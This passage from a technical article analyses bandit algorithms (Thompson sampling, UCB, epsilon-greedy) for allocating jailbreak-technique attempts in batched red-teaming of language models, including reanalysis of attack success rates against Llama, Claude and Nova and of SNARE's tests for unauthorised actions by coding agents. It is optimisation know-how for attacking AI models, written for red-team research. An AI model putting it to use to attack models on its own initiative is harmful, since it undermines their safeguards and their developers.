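Liu and colleagues object that virtual loss can discourage workers from choosing the same branch even when it is clearly the best. The same can happen with attack techniques. Suppose technique A has 8 successes in 10 attempts and technique D has 4 in 10. Under a flat prior, the probability that D is better is 0.04, so Thompson sampling would give D an average of 1.6 attempts in a batch of 40. Optimistic initialisation with provisional failures gives D 11 attempts.

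This happens because, as the batch grows, the rule keeps the estimates of the techniques it is using roughly equal, so n + p + c becomes proportional to s + c. Each technique's total number of attempts, finished and pending, therefore follows its number of successes rather than its probability of being the best. The effect is strongest when the batch is large compared with the record. With a longer record, such as 80 successes in 100 attempts for A and 40 in 100 for D, A would get all 40 attempts.

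The number of imaginary successes now matters too. With c = 5 in the original example, the division is 27, 12 and 1 instead of 35, 5 and 0.

A milder correction counts pending attempts in UCB's bonus but leaves the observed rate alone. Liu and colleagues tested it on 15 Atari games with 16 workers, and it scored significantly better than virtual loss on seven of them. They also tried virtual loss with adjustable penalties on 12 games, but no single setting worked well on all of them. In the molecular-design experiments, however, ordinary virtual loss had the higher average score. *Practical Massively Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to Molecular Design* reports 11.9 for ordinary virtual loss and 10.4 for the milder correction, with 1,024 workers and ten runs per method, although the scores varied a lot between runs. Both versions remain in use, for instance in *Particle Monte Carlo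 Tree Search* (2026). The milder one can't help optimistic initialisation or the greedy part of epsilon-greedy, since neither has a bonus to shrink.

### Filling in a guess for the missing result

Researchers in Bayesian optimisation have the same problem. They use a statistical model to search for the best setting of an expensive process, such as a chemical experiment. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a result and an uncertainty for every possible setting. In 2010, David Ginsbourger and co-authors proposed two ways of choosing a batch. Both enter a made-up result for each pending experiment, update the model as if that result were real, and then choose the next experiment.

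The constant liar method enters the same made-up value, the "lie", for every pending experiment. *Investigating Bayesian optimization for expensive-to-evaluate black box functions* (2022) describes how the program replaces the lies with real results at the end of the batch. The lie may be the lowest or the highest result seen so far, and *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions* (2016) describes a third version that builds one batch with each and keeps the more promising one. With success-or-failure verdicts, the low lie counts each pending attempt as a failure and the high lie counts it as a success. The high lie would therefore keep B's estimate at 1 and give B all 40 attempts again.

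*Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs* (2019) describes the kriging believer method, which uses the model's mean prediction in place of each pending result ("kriging" is another name for Gaussian-process prediction). In the red-teaming example, A's posterior is Beta(9,3), with a mean of 0.75. A pending attempt would add 0.75 of a success and 0.25 of a failure, giving Beta(9.75,3.25). The mean stays at 0.75, but the uncertainty shrinks. This helps a rule such as UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, but a greedy rule would still send every attempt to A.

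Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, apply this idea to UCB under the name of hallucinated observations. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty depends on which settings the experimenter has tested but not on the results, so the program can update it before any result arrives. Their rule chooses the setting x with the highest value of

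μ(x) + √β · σ(x),

where μ comes from the last real results and σ also counts the pending experiments. The danger is overconfidence, because late in the batch σ reflects information that nobody has yet. They correct for this by increasing β. They then prove that the bound on regret grows only by a constant factor compared with choosing one experiment at a time, provided that the batch size grows very slowly with the length of the run.

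In practice, made-up results don't fully replace real ones. *Hybrid Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2012) tested a constant liar, using the predicted mean as the made-up result, on eight benchmark problems in batches of 5 and 10. This method was competitive with one of the best batch methods of the time but consistently worse than choosing one experiment at a time.

It may still do better than Thompson sampling. *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds* (Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno, 2026) compared several batch methods on synthetic functions, standard benchmarks and simulations built from real data, with 100 runs per condition. The kriging believer and the paper's randomised version performed about equally well. Thompson sampling with independent draws often did worse than the randomised version, probably because it explored too much. Sugiura and colleagues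 also point out that independent draws ignore the rest of the batch, so the batch can have too little variety.

This is the best evidence against a special advantage for Thompson sampling, but the setting is quite different from red-teaming. The synthetic problems had 10,000 possible settings and little noise, so one experiment gave the model a lot of information about neighbouring settings, and a near-duplicate added little. Methods were scored on the best single result they found. Red-teaming verdicts are very noisy, and a tester needs many attempts with the same technique to estimate its success rate, so repeats within a batch are much less wasteful.

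### Dividing epsilon-greedy's random share

Epsilon-greedy already explores within a batch, but chance decides where its few exploratory attempts go. With ε = 0.1 and 40 attempts, a program can instead reserve exactly four attempts for exploration, giving one to each of the three techniques and rotating the fourth among them from batch to batch. The techniques still average 37.3, 1.3 and 1.3 attempts, but B now gets at least one in every batch.

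The gain from taking turns is larger for a longer library. With a taxonomy the size of AutoPI's, 34 exploratory attempts cover all 34 techniques if the techniques take turns, whereas random picks would leave about 12 untried. At four exploratory attempts per batch, though, a full pass still takes nine batches.

An even division still treats C, with its ten failures, like the unknown B. A tester could instead give each exploratory attempt to the technique with the fewest attempts so far, including pending ones. All four would then go to B, for a division of 36, 4 and 0. *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) similarly combines UCB with pure exploration in the same batch and proves bounds on the regret. The tester still has to set the exploratory share, which stays the same however much doubt the record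 leaves.

Another repair limits how often a batch may repeat one technique. Desautels and colleagues consider the strictest version, in which the program ranks the options by score and takes each only once. They reject it for their problem because neighbouring settings have similar scores, so the batch would still cluster. In red-teaming, this version couldn't fill a batch of 40 from a library of three techniques. With a limit of 20 attempts per technique, optimistic initialisation would give 20 each to B and A. The limit sets this split, which would be the same if A had succeeded in 800 of 1,000 attempts.

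### Why Thompson sampling can ignore pending attempts

Thompson sampling doesn't need these corrections, as Hernández-Lobato, Requeima and colleagues (2017) explain in *Parallel and Distributed Thompson Sampling for Large-scale Accelerated Exploration of Chemical Space*. If the program simulated a verdict for each pending attempt from its posterior, updated the posterior with those verdicts, and then made its draw, the updates would on average leave the posterior unchanged. The program can therefore skip the simulation and draw from the original posterior.

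B shows this in one line. Its flat prior gives a pending attempt a probability of 1/2 of success. A success would change the density to 2x and a failure would change it to 2(1 − x), and the average is

½ · 2x + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1,

which is the flat density again. Sugiura and colleagues arrive at the same point from the other direction. Their randomised kriging believer enters random results drawn from the model in place of the mean, and when they combine it with Thompson sampling, it reduces to ordinary parallel Thompson sampling.

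Adding provisional failures to Thompson sampling would therefore be a mistake. Counting three pending attempts with B as failures would change its posterior from Beta(1,1) to Beta(1,4) and lower the probability that B beats A from 0.25 to 0.011 before any verdicts had arrived.

This argument requires an independent draw for every attempt. One shared draw for the whole batch would send all 40 attempts to one technique, as the previous section showed. The program can also take the top m techniques from one draw, as SNARE does. If it split the example's batch equally between the top two, A would virtually always be one of them, and the other would be B 92% of the time and C 8%. On average, A, B and C would get 20, 18.3 and 1.7 attempts, compared with 30, 10 and 0 for independent draws.

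Taking the top m is a good method when every round must use m different arms. *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2015) studies this problem, which arises when filling m advertising slots on a web page, and proves that taking the top m from one draw achieves the lowest possible regret in the long run. However, the paper measures regret against using each of the m best arms once. With success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and two attempts per round, that would yield an average of 1.0 success per round, while using the best technique twice would yield 1.2.

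AdversaryPilot, an open-source planning tool for red-teaming, appears to use a top-m method. According to its developer's *AI Red Team Strategy*, the program draws a value from each technique's beta posterior, combines it with a compatibility score, and recommends the highest-ranking techniques from its library of 70. The compatibility score has seven parts, including cost and how well the technique suits the target. The user runs the recommended techniques with other software and imports the results, which update the posteriors. Ranking the techniques already moves the choices away from the posterior shares, and the compatibility score moves them further, since a technique can rank highly because of its low cost. That may be sensible for planning a test, but results about ordinary Thompson sampling don't automatically carry over to it.

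### What remains distinctive

The next table compares the batch versions on the 40-attempt example, using the same posterior means as before to calculate expected successes.

| Rule | A | B | C | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic initialisation, provisional failures, c = 1 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 28.8 |
| Optimistic initialisation, provisional failures, c = 5 | 27 | 12 | 1 | 26.3 |
| Epsilon-greedy, random share divided evenly | 37.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 28.8 |
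| UCB, provisional failures | 22 | 14 | 4 | 23.8 |
| Thompson sampling, independent draws | 30 | 10 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Thompson sampling, top two of one draw | 20 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 24.3 |

Optimistic initialisation can divide a batch among techniques in nearly the same way as Thompson sampling with one extra term in its formula, but Thompson sampling avoids the bookkeeping. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues can send one posterior to many computers and let each make its own choice. They keep a central list of pending choices only to avoid testing the same molecule twice.

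Keeping the record is easy when a single selector starts every attempt. The selector still has to handle attempts that never finish, because otherwise a crashed attempt would count as a failure for the rest of the run.

Thompson sampling also has no exploration rate to set, but it needs a prior, which also affects how much it explores. B's ten attempts come entirely from its flat prior. If the tester started B at Beta(1,3), which has a mean success rate of 0.25, the probability that B beats A would fall to 0.027 and B would get about one attempt in the batch. The prior affects an untried technique at least as much as c does in optimistic initialisation. AdversaryPilot sets its priors from published benchmark results, so a technique that did badly on those benchmarks is initially less likely to be selected on a new target.

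## How much does waiting for results cost?

Waiting for verdicts reduces the number of successes over a whole run because the selector keeps starting attempts with a poor technique until the verdicts against it arrive. For the earlier library of three techniques, with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, dividing a budget of 500 attempts evenly gives an expected regret of 100. A selector with no verdicts and no prior information can't do better on average.

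### Fixed and decaying ε

Epsilon-greedy loses successes even if every verdict arrives immediately. With ε = 0.1, the 0.02 successes per attempt lost to random picks add up to 10 over 500 attempts and 1,000 over 50,000. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, contrast this linear growth with the logarithmic growth of better rules, under which each doubling of the run adds about the same number of lost successes. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, no rule can make losses grow more slowly than logarithmically.

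A shrinking ε avoids the linear growth. Auer and colleagues set it at attempt n to

ε_n = min(1, cK / (d²·n)),

where c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best success rate and the second best. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is roughly ln n, the total number of random picks grows only logarithmically. Each technique still gets about (c/d²)·ln n of them, which is enough to make it increasingly unlikely that bad luck keeps the wrong technique in the lead.

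This guarantee is of little use at red-teaming scale. The theorem gives logarithmic regret only when c is about 5 or more. With c = 5, K = 3 and d = 0.2, the formula keeps ε at 1 for the first 375 attempts, and about 483 of the 500 attempts would use a randomly chosen technique.

Smaller values of c can work well in practice. Auer and colleagues simulated runs of 100,000 plays on seven sets of success rates, and the decaying rule with its best c almost always had the lowest regret. But they set d to the true gap and searched for a good c for each problem, because no single value worked reasonably well on all seven. Performance dropped quickly when c was badly chosen. A red-teamer knows neither the true gap nor a good c in advance, so for a few hundred attempts, a fixed ε that loses about 10 successes may well be the safer choice.

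### What delay adds

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how to adapt any bandit rule to late verdicts. The program keeps a queue of unused verdicts for each technique. When the rule chooses technique B, the program gives it a verdict from B's queue instead of starting a new attempt, and the rule makes its next choice. If B's queue is empty, the program keeps starting attempts with B until a verdict on B arrives.

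Attempts with the same technique are statistically interchangeable, so the rule inside the program makes the same choices, on average, as it would with no delay. The only extra cost comes from attempts that the program has started but the rule has not yet used. For each technique, their number can't exceed G_i, the largest number of attempts with technique i that are ever pending at once. This gives

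regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i · E[G_i],

where Δ_i is the gap between the best success rate and that of technique i.

In the three-technique library, the gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. With 16 workers and verdicts that return one at a time, at most 15 attempts are pending at any choice, so the delay adds at most 0.6 × 15 = 9 to the regret. Batches of 50 add at most 29. These limits don't grow with the length of the run, so the delay hardly matters over 50,000 attempts but can matter a lot over 500. For batches of 250, the limit is 149, which is more than the regret from ignoring verdicts altogether in a 500-attempt run.

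Joulani and colleagues also prove a bound for UCB without the queues, using only the verdicts that have arrived. The delay term is the same. The rest of the bound comes to about 375 successes in this example, but using the worst technique throughout would lose at most 200.

These are upper bounds, and Joulani and colleagues had no matching lower bound to show that a better rule must lose as much. *Online Learning of Energy Consumption for Navigation of Electric Vehicles* (Åkerblom, Chen and Chehreghani, 2023) cites a later lower bound for two arms that also grows in proportion to the batch size. Some loss is unavoidable because the selector has to choose the first batch before it has any verdicts. In a first batch of n attempts, it loses an average of 0.2n successes in this library, whichever rule it follows.

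All of this relies on two assumptions, one of which is that success rates stay fixed during the run. If the rates may change arbitrarily, which bandit theorists call the "adversarial" case, delay multiplies Joulani and colleagues' bound instead of adding a fixed amount to it. Their method for this case runs a separate copy of the rule for each pending attempt, plus one for the next attempt. With 15 attempts pending, there are 16 copies, each learning from a sixteenth of the verdicts. If the undelayed bound is proportional to √n, the new one is proportional to 16·√(n/16), which is four times as large. Waiting would therefore lose more successful attacks if the target's developers were patching it during the test.

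The other assumption is that an attempt's delay is independent of its verdict. This is false for a technique whose conversations stop at the first success, because its successes come back sooner than its failures. Early in a run with many workers, the technique will look better than it is. Waiting for a complete batch removes this bias.

### Thompson sampling with batches that grow

Kalkanlı and Özgür prove that batching does not change Thompson sampling's long-run regret if batch sizes grow more slowly than exponentially, which includes batches of any fixed size. The proof assumes that one technique is strictly best and uses normal distributions for the posteriors. As T grows, regret divided by ln T approaches the sum of 2/Δ_i over the inferior techniques, the same limit as when each verdict arrives immediately.

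Their argument starts from how quickly Thompson sampling stops choosing an inferior technique. After m attempts with the technique, the probability of choosing it again is roughly exp(−Δ²m/2). When m reaches 2·ln T/Δ², that probability is about 1/T, so even a large batch will contain very few attempts with it.

For a gap of 0.2 and T = 500, however, 2·ln T/Δ² is 311, so the second-best technique would use more than half the budget before the argument applied. Beta posteriors narrow faster on success-or-failure verdicts, and the figure for them is about 77, which is still more than one batch of 50. A theorem about the limit can also leave out the loss from the first batch, because any fixed loss divided by ln T goes to zero as T grows.

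In other results, the batches grow exponentially, so a very long run needs very few updates. Karbasi and colleagues end a batch as soon as any technique's attempt count reaches a power of two. A technique can double its count only about log₂ T times in T attempts, so N techniques produce at most on the order of N·log T batches. At every choice, the selector has verdicts for more than half of its attempts with each technique it has tried. Its posteriors are therefore never much wider than they would be without delay, so regret plausibly grows at the same rate as it would without delay.

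Karbasi and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and flat beta priors, regret grows logarithmically for any fixed set of success rates, at the best possible rate up to a constant factor. For the worst set of rates, which may depend on T, they prove that regret is at most of order √(NT·ln T), the same bound as for ordinary Thompson sampling with beta priors.

With ten techniques and 500 attempts, this schedule would use at most about 65 batches. If one technique got 400 attempts and the others about 11 each, it would use about 45. Many early batches are tiny because the first attempt with any technique ends the batch, so a tester with 50 workers would leave nearly all of them idle at the start.

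Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021), in *Batched Thompson Sampling*, reduce the expected number of batches further by counting cycles instead of attempts. A cycle begins with one technique and ends at the first attempt with a different one, so A, A, A, B is one cycle, and so is a run of a thousand A's followed by a B. A batch ends when the number of cycles containing some technique has grown by a chosen factor α, such as 2. The total number of batches is then at most

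1 + K + K·log_α(T/K),

which is of order log T for a fixed library. In expectation it is only of order log log T. Every cycle contains at least one attempt with an inferior technique, and Thompson sampling makes only about log T of those, so there are about log T cycles. Doubling the number of cycles from batch to batch then takes about log log T batches.

The assumptions are rewards between 0 and 1, a single best technique, and normal posteriors wide enough for the chosen α. The regret is of order log T for fixed success rates and of order √(KT·log T) in the worst case.

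For two techniques, the proof splits the run into early and late batches. There are few early cycles, and each contains a bounded number of inferior attempts on average. In the late batches, the probability of selecting the inferior technique is so small that it is tried at most twice in total. This bounds the number of inferior attempts by 48C·ln T/Δ² + 2, where C is at least 2. For a gap of Δ = 0.2 and a run of T = 500 attempts, the bound is at least 14,900, about thirty times the length of the run.

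The rule performs much better than its bound. In Kalkanlı and Özgür's simulations, which had 100,000 attempts and two or five arms, it matched ordinary Thompson sampling with roughly 100 batches. But those batches averaged about 1,000 attempts each, and the selector had a very long run to recover from early mistakes.

The other paper by Kalkanlı and Özgür uses a simpler schedule, which a tester could calculate by hand. The size of the next batch is 1 divided by the second-highest selection probability, rounded down. In the 40-attempt example, B's probability was 0.25, so the next batch would have four attempts instead of 40. If B's probability fell to 0.03, the next batch would have 33. On average, each batch therefore includes at most one attempt with the second most likely technique, and batches become large only when one technique is clearly ahead.

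### Equal batches in a short run

Red-teaming systems often use batches of equal size, for which the evidence is less encouraging. Karbasi and colleagues compared growing batches with equal ones on ten arms with success-or-failure rewards, averaging over 1,000 simulated runs. Thompson sampling with growing batches had practically the same regret as ordinary Thompson sampling. With the same number of equal batches, it did worse than undelayed UCB for the first few hundred attempts and caught up later. At 1,000 attempts, regret was still much higher with four times as many equal batches than with growing ones.

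This comparison of short runs doesn't contradict the theorem about equal batches, which covers an endless run. Equal batches are too large at the beginning, when the selector has almost no data, and smaller than necessary at the end, when another update rarely changes anything. Most red-teaming runs are short enough for this to matter.

### Simulated delays

Chapelle and Li's simulation is the most direct comparison of Thompson sampling and UCB under delay. It imitates a news site that recommends articles from a pool of ten. At each step, a new article with an unknown click rate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of replacing an old one. Click rates come from a Beta(4,4) distribution, centred on 0.5. The selector receives results only every δ steps. The table gives the average regret over 100 runs of a million steps each.

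| Steps between updates (δ) | Thompson sampling | UCB | UCB regret as a multiple of Thompson sampling's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,105 | 24,145 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 9,049 | 25,662 | 2.84 |
| 32 | 9,451 | 28,148 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 11,550 | 37,141 | 3.22 |
| 316 | 21,594 | 77,687 | 3.60 |
| 1,000 | 59,256 | 226,220 | 3.82 |

Thompson sampling's regret barely rises with delays of up to 32 steps, but it is 27% higher at 100 steps and 6.5 times as high at 1,000. At those two longer delays, UCB's regret is 54% higher and 9.4 times as high as it is with no delay. Chapelle and Li conclude that Thompson sampling is more robust to long delays, and the figures support this. However, UCB's regret was already 2.65 times Thompson sampling's with no delay, so most of the gap between the rules isn't due to waiting. The UCB in this simulation also ignores pending attempts, so the table doesn't show how it would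 perform if it provisionally counted them as failures or let them shrink its bonus.

The simulation also does not include epsilon-greedy. Chapelle and Li tested epsilon-greedy on two larger problems, in which a statistical model predicted clicks from features of the user. In the first, they simulated clicks on real advertisements and updated the model once an hour, after about 13,000 choices. The regret was 3.7% to 4.5% for Thompson sampling, depending on how widely it explored, and 5.0% to 5.2% for epsilon-greedy. Always choosing the advertisement with the highest prediction gave 5.0%, so epsilon-greedy's random picks did not reduce regret. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of users already caused some exploration, and that a random advertisement was usually a very poor choice.

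The second problem used 34 million recorded visits to Yahoo's front page, with updates every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. UCB did well with short delays but much worse with long ones, while the randomised rules, including epsilon-greedy, declined less. With a one-hour delay, Thompson sampling was significantly better than all the others.

These results favour Thompson sampling, but the percentages don't transfer directly to red-teaming. A news site replaces one article at a time and already has a good deal of data on the other nine, whereas a red-teaming run usually starts with no verdicts and ends after a few hundred attempts.

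### Attempts or hours

So far we have counted attempts. If the tester is short of time instead, the comparison between complete batches and one-by-one verdicts can reverse. *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) analyses both for Gaussian-process search with M workers, calling complete batches synchronous and one-by-one verdicts asynchronous.

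Parallel Thompson sampling has nearly the same guarantee as the serial version for the same number of finished experiments. Its bound on the gap between the best possible result and the best one found is larger by a factor that depends on how much information the pending experiments hold. With M workers, that factor becomes a constant after an initial phase whose length is about M times some power of log M. For 50 workers, M·ln M is 196 experiments, so the initial phase could take up much of a 500-attempt budget. The synchronous version does slightly better than the asynchronous one for a given number of experiments.

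The asynchronous version has the better bound when measured by time. Kandasamy and colleagues model experiment times as uniform, half-normal or exponential. Suppose 16 workers run attempts whose times are exponential with a mean of one minute. The slowest attempt in a batch of 16 then takes 3.4 minutes on average, so workers that wait for the whole batch finish about 284 attempts an hour, while workers that restart immediately finish 960. The extra attempts easily make up for choosing each technique without the verdicts of the 15 attempts still running. A tester who pays for each attempt and has no deadline should prefer batches, or better still, fewer workers.

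Kandasamy and colleagues also tried a version of asynchronous Thompson sampling that keeps workers away from experiments already in progress. On many problems it performed about the same as the plain version or slightly worse, which fits the earlier argument that Thompson sampling doesn't need to account for pending attempts.

### A run of 500 attempts

A tester using the earlier library, with success rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, can divide 500 attempts into equal batches in several ways. The last column of the table gives the average regret in the first batch, before the selector has any information.

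| Batch size | Updates before later choices | Regret in the first batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 9 | 10 |
| 250 | 1 | 50 |
| 500 | 0 | 100 |

With a single batch of 500, all the rules lose 100 successes on average, but the loss varies more under some rules than others. Thompson sampling with equal priors spreads the attempts evenly and loses close to 100 every time. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and fixed tie-breaking gives 467 attempts to the first technique on the list, so it loses about 10 if that technique is the best and about 190 if it is the worst.

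A single update cuts Thompson sampling's total regret by nearly half, to about 52 successes. The first batch of 250 attempts gives each technique about 83. By a normal approximation, the second batch then gives the second-best technique an average of only eight attempts and the worst almost none, which adds only 1.6 successes to the regret.

With optimistic initialisation and fixed tie-breaking, the same update does not help, because the second batch goes to the next untried technique whatever the verdicts are. The third technique is never tried, and the regret averages 100 over the possible orders of the list. Using provisional failures or random tie-breaking would prevent this.

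With batches of 50, Thompson sampling loses 10 successes in the first batch and about 2.5 in the second. Later batches draw on more verdicts and should lose fewer, so the total is between 13 and 33. Optimistic initialisation with fixed tie-breaking loses 30 while trying each technique for one batch, and about one more afterwards when it settles on the wrong technique. Moving from batches of 50 to serial attempts adds hundreds of updates but would save Thompson sampling at most those 13 to 33 successes, whereas going from 250 to 50 adds only a few updates and saves at least 19.

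These numbers depend on having only three techniques. In a library of 34, a first batch of 250 gives each technique about seven attempts. At seven attempts each, a technique with a success rate of 0.4 matches or beats one with a rate of 0.6 in 31% of cases, so a single update leaves much more uncertainty about which techniques work best. A first batch of 50 gives each technique only one or two attempts. A serial selector would also have little evidence after 50 attempts, so the disadvantage of batches of 50 relative to serial attempts is probably smaller in a large library than in a small one.

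Thompson sampling also keeps exploring in the last batch, even though no later choice can use the verdicts. In the run with two batches of 250, a greedy rule would lose about 0.2 successes in the second batch, compared with 1.6 for Thompson sampling. A tester who only wants successes could switch to the greedy rule for the last batch.

The results on growing batches suggest that testers limited to nine updates could do better by starting with smaller batches. Instead of ten batches of 50, they could use batches of 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 60, 80, 80, 90 and 90. The first batch then loses 2 successes instead of 10, and the selector has learned from four sets of verdicts after 60 attempts. With 50 workers, some would be idle in the first five batches, and each of the last five batches would need two rounds of attempts, so the run would take about 15 rounds instead of ten.

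## What have red-teaming experiments found?

Horal and colleagues compared four selection rules on real language models, using their library of seven techniques. Each simulation had two stages, like the competition they were preparing for. In the first, round-robin selection probed the target with 200 attempts, about 29 per technique. In the second, the rule being tested chose techniques for another 200 attempts, and only these counted towards the ASR. Epsilon-greedy used ε = 0.3, UCB used c = 2, and Thompson sampling used flat priors.

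| Target | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 57% | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Nova Pro | 80% | 85% | 87% | 87.5% |

Most of the gaps between the adaptive rules are small enough to be due to chance. With 200 attempts, an ASR near 85% has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the difference between two such ASRs has a standard error of about 3.6 points. On Llama and Nova, every gap between two adaptive rules is less than one standard error. On Claude, the 13.5-point gap between epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling is about 2.8 standard errors, if the attempts are independent. With nine such comparisons in the table, chance alone would produce at least one gap this large about 4% of the time. UCB's result on Claude is 1.8 standard errors above epsilon-greedy's and 1.1 below Thompson sampling's.

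Horal and colleagues write that all the adaptive rules significantly outperformed round-robin. The difference is clear on Claude, where the smallest gap is 5.9 standard errors, but the gaps on the other two targets are only 1.3 to 2.0 standard errors. The round-robin baseline on Llama may also be too low, because the paper's counts for each technique add up to 164 successes (82%), while its reported total is 156. If 164 is right, the adaptive rules gained only two or three percentage points on Llama.

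Choosing techniques well had little to gain on Llama. Across the four runs combined, four of the seven techniques succeeded between 85% and 87% of the time, two about 80%, and one 62%. At those rates, splitting attempts evenly among the techniques would give an expected ASR of 81%, and always using the best one would give 87%.

On Claude, the value of ε explains most of epsilon-greedy's shortfall. One technique was far ahead, with 240 successes in 334 attempts under UCB and Thompson sampling combined, or 72%. No other technique that those rules tried did better than 50%. Thompson sampling gave the leader 198 of its 200 attempts. Epsilon-greedy picks at random 30% of the time, and a random pick succeeds about as often as round-robin does, so its expected ASR is

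0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.29 = 0.59,

close to the observed 57%. With ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.68, slightly more than UCB achieved. The Claude result is therefore good evidence against ε = 0.3 when one technique is far ahead, but not against epsilon-greedy in general. A purely greedy rule, which Horal and colleagues did not test, would probably have matched Thompson sampling, because 29 probes per technique are usually enough to identify such a strong leader.

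The probes also make this an easy test of exploration, since every rule starts with a fair amount of data. In the competition, probes did not count towards the score. If all 400 attempts counted, Thompson sampling's overall ASR on Claude would be just under 50%, because half of the attempts went to round-robin.

### Techniques that got no attempts

The next table shows how each rule divided its 200 attempts on Llama. Each entry gives successes and attempts.

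| Technique | Round-robin | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 29 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 4 | none |
| 2 | 23 of 29 | 8 of 9 | 30 of 35 | 15 of 22 |
| 3 | 24 of 28 | 126 of 147 | 51 of 57 | 105 of 121 |
| 4 | 27 of 29 | 9 of 11 | 23 of 28 | 2 of 2 |
| 5 | 25 of 28 | 8 of 10 | 11 of 13 | none |
| 6 | 24 of 29 | 4 of 7 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 27 |
| 7 | 25 of 28 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 27 | 24 of 28 |

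Epsilon-greedy divided the attempts about as its formula predicts. The leading technique got 147, against an expected 149, and the others got between 6 and 11 each.

Thompson sampling's division of attempts is odder, because it never tried technique 5, which succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts under round-robin. If Thompson sampling had used the results of those 28 attempts, technique 5 would have had a Beta(26,4) posterior, and about a third of its draws would have been above 0.9. Even if technique 5 had only a 5% chance of being selected on each attempt, the chance of it never being selected in 200 attempts would be about 1 in 28,000. More likely, each rule had its own set of probes, and technique 5 did badly in Thompson sampling's set. It would have needed to succeed in roughly 20 or fewer of 28 probes, which happens about 3% of the time for a technique with a true success rate of 86%. Epsilon-greedy's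 choices also suggest separate probes, because it clearly favoured technique 3, which ranks only fourth in the round-robin column.

Thompson sampling missed few if any successes by skipping technique 5, since techniques 3 and 5 have almost the same success rate in the pooled data. But a tester who saw only the Thompson sampling run would have no recent evidence that technique 5 works.

Horal and colleagues chose UCB to select techniques in the competition because it performed well on all three targets and kept using more of the library. They valued this breadth because they knew nothing about the models they would face. UCB tried all seven techniques on both Llama and Nova, while Thompson sampling tried five on Llama and three on Nova. On Claude, UCB tried four and Thompson sampling tried two.

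UCB's wider spread comes largely from its constant, c = 2. If the counts include the probes, then at the end of the Claude run a technique with only its 29 probes has a bonus of 2·√(ln 400 / 29) = 0.91, while the leader, with about 164 attempts, has a bonus of 0.38. A technique that succeeds 20% of the time therefore scores about the same as one that succeeds 72% of the time. With c = 1, the bonuses would be half as large and the leader would be well ahead.

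UCB did worse in the competition itself. In the second tournament, the team used it to make 200 attempts against each of five models defended by other teams, and its ASR ranged from 15.5% to 66%. It left between two and four of its seven techniques untried on each model. On three of the five models, its most-used technique was not the most successful one. On the first model, for example, it chose a technique with a 25% success rate 111 times and one with a 44% success rate 69 times. The gap between these success rates is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not just chance. One likely cause is that the team's own judge models guided the selector, while the organisers scored the attempts with a code-analysis tool and human annotators.

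### The second selector

For five of the seven techniques, a second selector also chose one of ten categories of harmful goal. Horal and colleagues tested the same four rules for this selector on Llama, with UCB still choosing the technique. The ASR was 84% for round-robin, 85% for UCB, 86.5% for Thompson sampling and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy. They chose epsilon-greedy because it tried a broad range of categories at first and then moved quickly to those that worked.

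The evidence for this choice is weak. Epsilon-greedy's lead over round-robin is one standard error, and its lead over Thompson sampling is two successes in 200 attempts. UCB's problem was that it had too few attempts for its number of arms. The category selector learned separately for each technique, so five techniques and ten categories made 50 arms. UCB tries every arm once before it repeats any, and with fewer than 200 attempts it had only about three per arm. It therefore divided its attempts almost evenly among the categories, with shares between 8.7% and 11.6%. Epsilon-greedy gave 24.2% of its attempts to its most-used category, and Thompson sampling gave 26.8% to its own.

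They report one attack success rate (ASR) for each rule and target, without repeated runs, and don't say whether the selector worked in batches. The comparison therefore can't test the earlier predictions about rules that repeat one technique for a whole batch.

### Thompson sampling in batches of ten

SNARE, the system that Qu and colleagues built to test coding agents, is much closer to the parallel case. Its selector picks ten cells per round and updates the beta posteriors once all ten verdicts have arrived. A full run has 50 rounds, or 500 tests. Only three tests run at the same time, so a selector that updated after every verdict would choose each test with at most two verdicts outstanding. The batch size of ten is therefore a design choice rather than a hardware limit. Qu and colleagues wanted batches small enough for the posteriors to stay current.

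Quotas limit how Thompson sampling allocates the 500 tests. The 120 cells belong to 24 kinds of unauthorised action. In every round, the program first picks cells from kinds with fewer than 15 tests, in order of their draws. It fills any remaining places in the batch with the highest draws among kinds with fewer than 30 tests. A batch can include several cells of the same kind, so it can take a kind past 30. The program uses the extra verdicts to update the posteriors but leaves those tests out of the final evaluation set.

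Running the minimum of 15 tests on each of the 24 kinds takes 360 tests, or roughly the first 36 rounds, and leaves 140 for the selector to allocate freely. Each kind can receive only 15 more before it reaches the maximum, so the free tests must cover at least ten kinds. Even a perfect selector could gain little under these limits. If ten kinds trigger unauthorised actions 6% of the time and the other 14 do so 3% of the time, an even split of 500 tests would find about 21 cases. A selector that gave all of its free tests to the ten better kinds would find about 24.

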